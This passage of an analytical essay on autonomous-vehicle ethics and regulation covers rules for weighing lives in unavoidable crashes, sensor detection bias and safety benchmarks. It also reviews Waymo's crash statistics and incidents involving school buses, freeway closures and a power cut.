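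UN Regulation No. 185 may contain no ban on weighing personal characteristics. Sidley's summary of its sister text, the draft global technical regulation, quotes the duty to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions but mentions no such ban. This is weak evidence, because a summary can leave out a clause. A duty to reduce severity would not by itself stop a car from steering towards whoever was most likely to survive.

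China's science ministry published ethics guidelines on 23 July 2025. Li (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, reports that they prioritise human life inside and outside the vehicle. In an unavoidable accident, the system should "highly respect life" and look for ways to minimise harm. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, quotes Gong Ke, a member of the national ethics subcommittee on AI, as saying that the guidelines also address algorithmic discrimination. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation* lists fairness among the guidelines' basic principles.

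None of these accounts mentions a specific ban on considering age or on sacrificing one person to save several. On its own, an instruction to minimise harm is close to the utilitarian rule that the German commission rejected. Five months later, *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a paper on Chinese regulation, still found that conflicts between passengers' and pedestrians' right to life needed a clearer answer.

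The bans will also be hard to enforce. The EU regulation requires vehicles to record when emergency operation starts and ends, with the time, the position and, where appropriate, the reason. The German bill requires storing data such as speed and acceleration in accidents and near-accidents. Neither list includes how the software classified the people around the vehicle or which alternatives it rejected. An investigator would learn more by replaying the crash in simulation, replacing a child with an adult of the same size and movements, and checking whether the car behaves differently.

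### Counting the number of people

The best case for counting people is the commission's argument that it is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be in a crash. Suppose a fleet faces 100 crashes in which a car must hit either a lone pedestrian or a group of three. Choosing at random would injure about 200 people, while always hitting the lone pedestrian would injure 100. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people would therefore be safer if the car always hit the lone pedestrian. Gogoll and Müller use similar reasoning to argue for a mandatory setting.

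But not everyone is equally likely to be in each position. About 50 of the people injured under the random rule would be alone, compared with all 100 under the rule that spares groups, so a person who usually walks or cycles alone would face twice the risk to keep people in groups safe. The rule that spares groups therefore fails the commission's own condition that programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally.

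A defender could reply that hardly any safety measure benefits everyone equally, and that following the slow cyclist also fails the test, because it makes the cyclist much safer than squeezing past would but exposes the passenger to a small extra risk. This is a good objection to the word "equally", but it does not show that a loss to one group is acceptable whenever the total risk falls. It would be reasonable to ask at least that the people who lose are not already the most exposed.

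Counting lives is easiest to defend when everyone involved is already in danger. If a car must hit either a group of three or a lone pedestrian, each person in the group can ask why their additional life should make no difference to the choice, and the lone pedestrian cannot complain that the car endangered someone who was otherwise safe. The lone pedestrian can still ask for an equal chance of being spared, which only a random choice would provide. Public support for saving more people doesn't settle which claim should prevail.

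### Counting age

A child who dies loses more years of life than a pensioner does, so people can want cars to favour children without believing that children are worth more. A rule that favours the young could also treat people equally over their whole lives, because everyone who grows old was young first.

People who are already old when the rule begins would face the greater risk it places on the old without having had its protection when they were young. A more serious problem is that life expectancy depends on more than age. Women live longer than men on average, and rich people live longer than poor people, so by the same reasoning a car should hit a poor man rather than a rich woman of the same age. Anyone who accepts the rule but rejects that result needs a reason to count differences in life expectancy due to age but not those due to sex or wealth.

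TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", begins with the choice between hitting a child and hitting an older person. Removing age from the software doesn't quite take that decision away from programmers, because a rule such as always braking in lane also determines whom the car hits. A ban on using age does ensure that nobody dies because the software counted old age against them, which is a good reason to keep the ban when public opinion on age depends so much on the question asked.

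### Worth and vulnerability

A ban on valuing people differently still allows a car to give some people more room than others. Suppose a car is driving between a child on its left and an adult on its right. If it stays in the middle, it will hit the child 4 times in a million passes and the adult once, because children step into the road more often. Moving slightly to the right changes these figures to 2 and 1.5. If both would suffer the same injury, a planner that weighted their injuries equally would give the child more room, because this reduces total collisions from 5 to 3.5 per million passes.

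To separate worth from vulnerability, an examiner can swap the two people's identities while keeping the probability and severity of injury at each position the same. If the car's choice changes, it is weighing their worth. The planner above would pass, because it would give as much room to a drunk adult who was equally likely to step out. Vulnerability and worth can even favour different people. Older people are more easily killed, so a planner that minimised deaths would often protect a pensioner ahead of a young adult, whereas one that counted years of life would do the reverse.

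Whether a planner may estimate injuries from age or body size depends on which text applies. The German commission bans any distinction based on "physical constitution" in an unavoidable accident, which on a plain reading includes how fragile someone is. The EU regulation is less clear, since it bans weighting by personal characteristics but calls for vehicles to consider vulnerability. The two are compatible if vulnerability means the kind of road user, such as a pedestrian or a car occupant, as it mostly does in the Munich planner's harm formula.

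Even the distinction between how people travel and their physical constitution is blurred. The regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users a vehicle may have to detect, and a wheelchair reveals something about both. Few people would object to a car that gave a wheelchair user extra time to cross.

A strict ban can lead to more deaths. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and the impact would kill the younger one 10% of the time and the older one 30% of the time. Over 100 such crashes, choosing at random would cause about 20 deaths, and always hitting the younger person would cause about 10. But younger people would then suffer all of these collisions because their bodies are sturdier, much as a harm-minimising car would penalise motorcyclists for wearing helmets by hitting them instead of riders without helmets.

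In ordinary driving, a car can usually protect a fragile person without shifting the danger to anyone else. Slowing down between the child and the adult would make both safer, so the car should try that before moving towards the adult. A sensible rule would let personal features increase the care a car must take around someone but never reduce the care it must take around others. The ban was written for cases where no option satisfies that rule.

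### Counting fault

Fault depends on what a person does, not on a personal characteristic, so the bans on weighing people by age or sex don't cover it. The German and EU provisions on unavoidable harm don't mention it either. The argument for counting fault is that careful people should not be harmed to protect those who break the rules. For example, a pedestrian who waits for the green light should not die to save one who ran across on red.

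On the other hand, no legal system punishes crossing on red with death, and a car cannot establish why someone crossed, as a trial could. A six-year-old who runs into the road has broken a rule but hardly deserves blame.

The Munich planner's responsibility discount gives a rule-breaker's life less weight. Gerdes's version of the duty of care avoids this while still protecting third parties from the danger the rule-breaker creates.

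The commission's rule about uninvolved people depends on whether someone takes part in creating the risk of traffic, not on whether they are at fault. A passenger in a perfectly driven car is blameless but still takes part in creating that risk, while a drunk pedestrian may be at fault and add very little to it. The commission did not define who counts as involved, which leaves unclear whether the rule protects cyclists, who travel on the road but bring far less danger to it than cars do.

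### Counting whether someone is a passenger

If anyone has to bear extra risk, there is a better case for choosing passengers than a pedestrian. Passengers benefit from the trip that creates the danger, and they have seat belts, airbags and a steel shell. A carmaker might argue that passengers have entrusted their lives to the vehicle and that nobody has a duty to die for strangers. The German commission accepts part of this argument, holding that nobody may impose a duty of self-sacrifice, even if that is the only way to save others.

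The commission's own example shows how hard it is to satisfy both principles. A car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and must either go over a cliff or endanger them. A human driver could choose to die. The commission objects to a programmer making that choice because other people would then determine the driver's fate, even if the decision were ethically correct. Yet if the children count as uninvolved, the driver must not sacrifice them either. The two principles are consistent only if driving on towards the children does not count as sacrificing them, which is hard to defend when the car itself is the danger.

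The EU rule is clearer, but it forbids only putting passengers ahead of people outside, not the opposite. Any setting of the ethical knob that weights the passenger's life above 0.5 would break the rule, while an altruist setting would apparently comply. In the cliff example, the regulation would therefore allow a car to sacrifice its passenger, although the German commission objected to requiring this.

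The EU regulation forbids ranking the safety of people outside the vehicle below that of its passengers, but this ban appears among the requirements for emergencies, so it does not directly cover a car behind a slow cyclist. For normal driving, the regulation requires appropriate distances and gives human life the highest priority. Squeezing past the cyclist makes the passenger slightly safer and puts the cyclist in much more danger. A planner that did this for the passenger's safety would be doing every day what the regulation forbids in an emergency, and saving a minute would justify the manoeuvre even less.

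### What sensors miss

All these rules assume that a car has accurate information about the people involved. The commission noted in 2017 that no available technology had all the information needed to assess the consequences of a crash reliably. Sensors have improved since then. A camera can usually distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian and help estimate a person's height, but it cannot detect a heart condition, and it may confuse a short adult with a child or miss passengers behind tinted windows. A rule that counted lives would therefore often rely on guesses about how many people were in the other car.

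Detection errors can also weigh people unintentionally. A person's height in a camera image is roughly

$$h = \frac{fH}{d}$$

where $H$ is their real height, $d$ is their distance from the camera and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 50 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches that size only at 32 metres. Suppose the software needs 34 pixels to recognise a person, and the car is doing 80 km/h on a rural road. If it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 40 metres to stop. It would stop before reaching the adult but hit the child at about 37 km/h, although nobody had told it to value children less.

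Software may also miss wheelchair users and others who seldom appear in its training images, as well as people whose skin or clothing contrasts little with a dark background. Lidar can detect some of them because it doesn't depend on daylight. Small remaining differences in detection rates can still mean that a system misses some groups far more often than others. For example, a system that detects 98% of adults and 90% of children in time misses children five times as often as adults.

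The EU's ban probably doesn't cover such errors, because a system that recognises children late does not "provide for" any weighting. The draft British principle against disproportionate increases in risk to any group suits the problem better, since it concerns results rather than intentions. A regulator could apply it by requiring separate detection rates for different groups, measured at the car's stopping distance. Developers would then have to label the people in their test images by age, skin tone and disability, even though the car must ignore these features when choosing between lives.

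## How much safer than people the vehicles must be

No autonomous system or human driver detects every child in time, so regulators have to decide how many injuries they will accept from a fleet. They could require autonomous vehicles to injure fewer people than the average human driver does, to match a careful and competent driver (the standard in British law), or to be far safer than either.

Whether a fleet is safer than the average driver depends on its results over millions of miles, while careful driving is largely about behaviour, so a fleet can meet one standard without meeting the other. Suppose human drivers injure 100 cyclists over a certain distance, 10 of them by passing too closely. A fleet that doubled the injuries from close passes but prevented all the others would injure 20 cyclists over the same distance, 80% fewer than human drivers, even though no examiner would consider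 its overtaking careful.

### What waiting would cost

People keep driving and crashing while regulators wait for better vehicles. The neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, puts American road deaths at about 115 a day and argues that demanding flawless machines prolongs this toll. In a study cited by Waymo, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared releasing vehicles slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that releasing them early prevented more harm.

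In a hypothetical country with 1,000 road deaths a year, autonomous vehicles could do half the driving. If they are 10% safer than people, they save 50 lives a year, or 500 over ten years. A government that kept them off the road for those ten years, until they were 90% safer, would lose those 500 lives and gain nothing, provided the technology improved equally fast either way. If experience on the road makes the technology improve faster, waiting would lose even more lives.

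But the same arithmetic can justify vehicles that are more dangerous than people. If the early vehicles were 10% worse, 500 more people would die over ten years. If experience with them brought the much safer vehicles forward by two years, it would save 900 lives, for a net gain of 400 lives. Most people would surely refuse that trade, because the 500 would die in an experiment they never agreed to join. Anyone who refuses it for that reason thinks total deaths are not the only thing that matters.

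### New risks for people who never agreed to them

Average safety can also improve while some people face more danger. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 900 car occupants and 100 pedestrians a year, and autonomous vehicles would injure 100 occupants and 150 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 75%, but pedestrian injuries would rise by 50%. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, warned the Department for Transport in 2025 that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences. It wants the careful driver standard to be "a floor, not a ceiling", and would count it as a harm if fear of the vehicles stopped people from walking or cycling.

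Supporters of early release can answer that pedestrians never agreed to the risks from human drivers either. That is true, but a court can punish a drunk driver, whereas a software fault affects every car in the fleet until the company fixes it. The objection is strongest if the vehicles endanger different people from those they save, and much weaker if every group becomes safer. Fleet data can help show which is happening.

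### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 crashes that injured somebody per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human-driven cars, a reduction of 82%. Waymo counts injuries to anyone inside or outside its car, and includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

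| Crashes with an injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These results are good evidence that Waymo, unlike the invented city above, has not made its passengers safer at the expense of vulnerable road users. Front-to-rear crashes fell least. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. A car that brakes or waits more often than people expect, for example by staying behind a slow cyclist, may make such crashes more likely.

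About 3 crashes seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the expected 58. With so few crashes, chance matters more, and a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers begin with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars drive. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. American regulators estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for them.

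They then adjust for location, since city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. If $h_k$ is the human crash rate in area $k$, $m_k$ is the distance Waymo's cars drive there and $M$ is their total distance, the benchmark is

$$B = \sum_k \frac{m_k}{M}\,h_k$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with the 4.8 that human drivers would average with the same mix of driving.

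The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both human drivers and Waymo. Crashes in police records involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing human crashes with individual Waymo cars would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

The adjustments are reasonable, and the main result does not depend on the most uncertain one, the allowance for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would be 74% lower. Waymo's newer cars don't explain much of the difference either. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Waymos drive some miles with no passenger who could get hurt, but crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent, and that measure doesn't depend on whether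 anyone is in the Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Because the IIHS finding on injuries agrees with Waymo's, Waymo's result is unlikely to come from a favourable choice of method.

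### What the crash figures leave out

The figures cannot yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. By chance, it would still have none about 7% of the time. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare death rates, and combines deaths with serious injuries instead.

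Pooling all the miles can also hide a recent decline in safety. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), points out that the company's software and vehicles keep changing. If a new version with five times the injury crash rate had driven the last 5 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Waymo replies that splitting the data leaves too few crashes for reliable statistics and that it tests every release before using it. The statistical point is fair, but it means the public has to trust the company's tests for the version now on the road.

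The record also covers a narrow range of conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped. None of the cities has much snow. Other companies' safety is unknown because they must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS identified 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that a human driver would have reported, but nobody can compare the two companies' crash rates without mileage.

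Finally, the benchmark is the average driver rather than a careful one. Waymo would like to compare its record with that of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the average driver's, so as a rough estimate, careful drivers would do better only if they had less than about a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as average. That seems unlikely, but crash rates don't show how often a car breaks important rules without hurting anyone.

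### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

American drivers must stop for a school bus while children are getting on or off. Texas officials reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and a recall in December 2025, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company thought its new software was sufficient and refused Texas officials' request to suspend service.

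The violations continued in 2026. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin sent a query about a stopped school bus to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Another Waymo passed a school bus on 25 March while children were boarding (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

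In these cases, the car's progress took priority over the law and the children's safety, whether or not anyone intended it. A careful driver would have waited. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January, so a regulator who used ordinary local drivers as the standard might have excused the Waymo. Nobody crashed, so the incident does not count against the company's 82% figure.

Education Week (2026) reports that on 23 January a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that she had come out from behind a tall SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimated from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

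If the model is right, the car reacted better than a careful driver would have from the same speed. But a careful driver might have chosen a lower speed. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports that video showed a queue of five vehicles at a nearby intersection, and a queue outside a school is a reason to expect children between the cars. Over a given distance, hard braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Since 17² − 6² is about 16², the Waymo would have stopped in time from roughly 16 mph. The company's comparison therefore leaves out the most important choice, how much time to give up for a larger margin of safety.

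The NTSB opened an investigation into the crash. Separately, school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo to offer no rides during drop-off and pickup, because of the bus violations. That would protect the children but inconvenience some passengers, and it would not depend on the software recognising every bus.

### Freeway closures and stalled cars

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones for much of 2026. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May, in June reported more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and began to restore the service in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer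 swerved in front of it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard", citing the danger around construction workers and equipment, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

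A careful driver would have followed the closure and stayed behind the patrol cars. The Waymos kept going and put workers at risk. The ban is consistent with the safety figures, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and counts only crashes. Regulators would have been wrong to wait until a car hit a worker, since repeated entries into work zones were already good evidence that this could happen.

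The opposite failure occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses. According to Slotkin, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The requests came faster than the staff could answer, so cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

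Here caution took priority over traffic flow. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 intersections where the signals were out. But a careful driver would have stopped, looked and taken their turn without asking anyone, and a group of stopped cars could delay a fire engine. A city supervisor called for a hearing, and Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

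That fix suits a dark intersection, but making the car more decisive everywhere would be dangerous. A car that proceeds more readily under uncertainty will block fewer intersections but may pass more stopped school buses. The company has to train the car to distinguish between these kinds of uncertainty, because a single caution setting cannot solve both problems.

### What people in Britain asked for

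Britain tested public opinion on its legal standard in six workshops, held in Leicester, in Stirling, and in and around the Norfolk village of Acle. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for people who don't drive. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that 84 people took part. They discussed casualty statistics, questioned an expert and judged scenarios.

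The share of respondents who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for autonomous vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Many had at first taken the phrase to mean an average driver, which they considered too low a standard, and changed their minds when the organisers explained that it meant a better one. Some still wanted a higher standard. One person in the rural non-drivers' group thought it should not be "based on humans and what humans do", while an urban non-driver thought machines deserved some of the leniency people receive.

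The change of mind depends on what participants thought they were accepting. The organisers showed them a graph with the careful and competent driver at the top of the range, and the report recommends setting the standard at the level of the very best drivers. Driving below the careful and competent standard can be an offence, so if only a small elite met it, most motorists would routinely be breaking the law. The public may therefore have approved a higher standard than the one Parliament set. If so, the government would need to make the standard stricter or explain it more accurately.

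When participants judged accident scenarios, they rarely excused the driver. When asked what evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes and 11 chose a comparison with a careful driver. They distrusted information from manufacturers. On this view, Waymo's crash record would be useful evidence but would not replace an independent examination of how its cars behave around school buses.

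The workshop participants were not a representative sample, but DG Cities, a consultancy that helped run the workshops, had surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, Suraci reports how many of them would be willing to use an autonomous vehicle at different levels of safety.

| Compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use it |
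|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

These answers show how safe people want the vehicles to be before they will ride in them, which may differ from what they think the law should allow. A pedestrian who would never ride in such a car might still prefer it to one with a drunk driver. "Much safer" could also mean almost any degree of improvement.

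People also underestimate the present danger. On average, respondents guessed that 11,402 people had died or suffered serious injuries on British roads in 2023, but the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believed the lower number and wanted to halve it would be aiming for about 5,700 casualties, an 81% cut from the real total. Demands that sound modest may therefore be strict, and people who learned the true figure might accept a smaller proportional improvement.

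### A bar that rises with the fleet

Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" to expand. One reason is the number of casualties. About 115 people die on American roads each day, or about 42,000 a year. If autonomous vehicles did all the driving and cut deaths by 82%, about 7,600 people would still die each year. A 95% cut would leave about 2,100. Either would be an enormous improvement, but the public might not tolerate thousands of deaths a year from products that a few companies control.

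Scale also changes what regulators should compare the vehicles with. For a small fleet, the main alternative to an autonomous trip is a trip with a human driver, so delaying a vehicle that is already safer leads to more deaths. Once several companies operate large fleets, the alternative may be a rival's safer software or a slower speed outside schools. If a company could then have prevented an injury at a reasonable cost, it would be a poor excuse that the average human driver used to injure more people.
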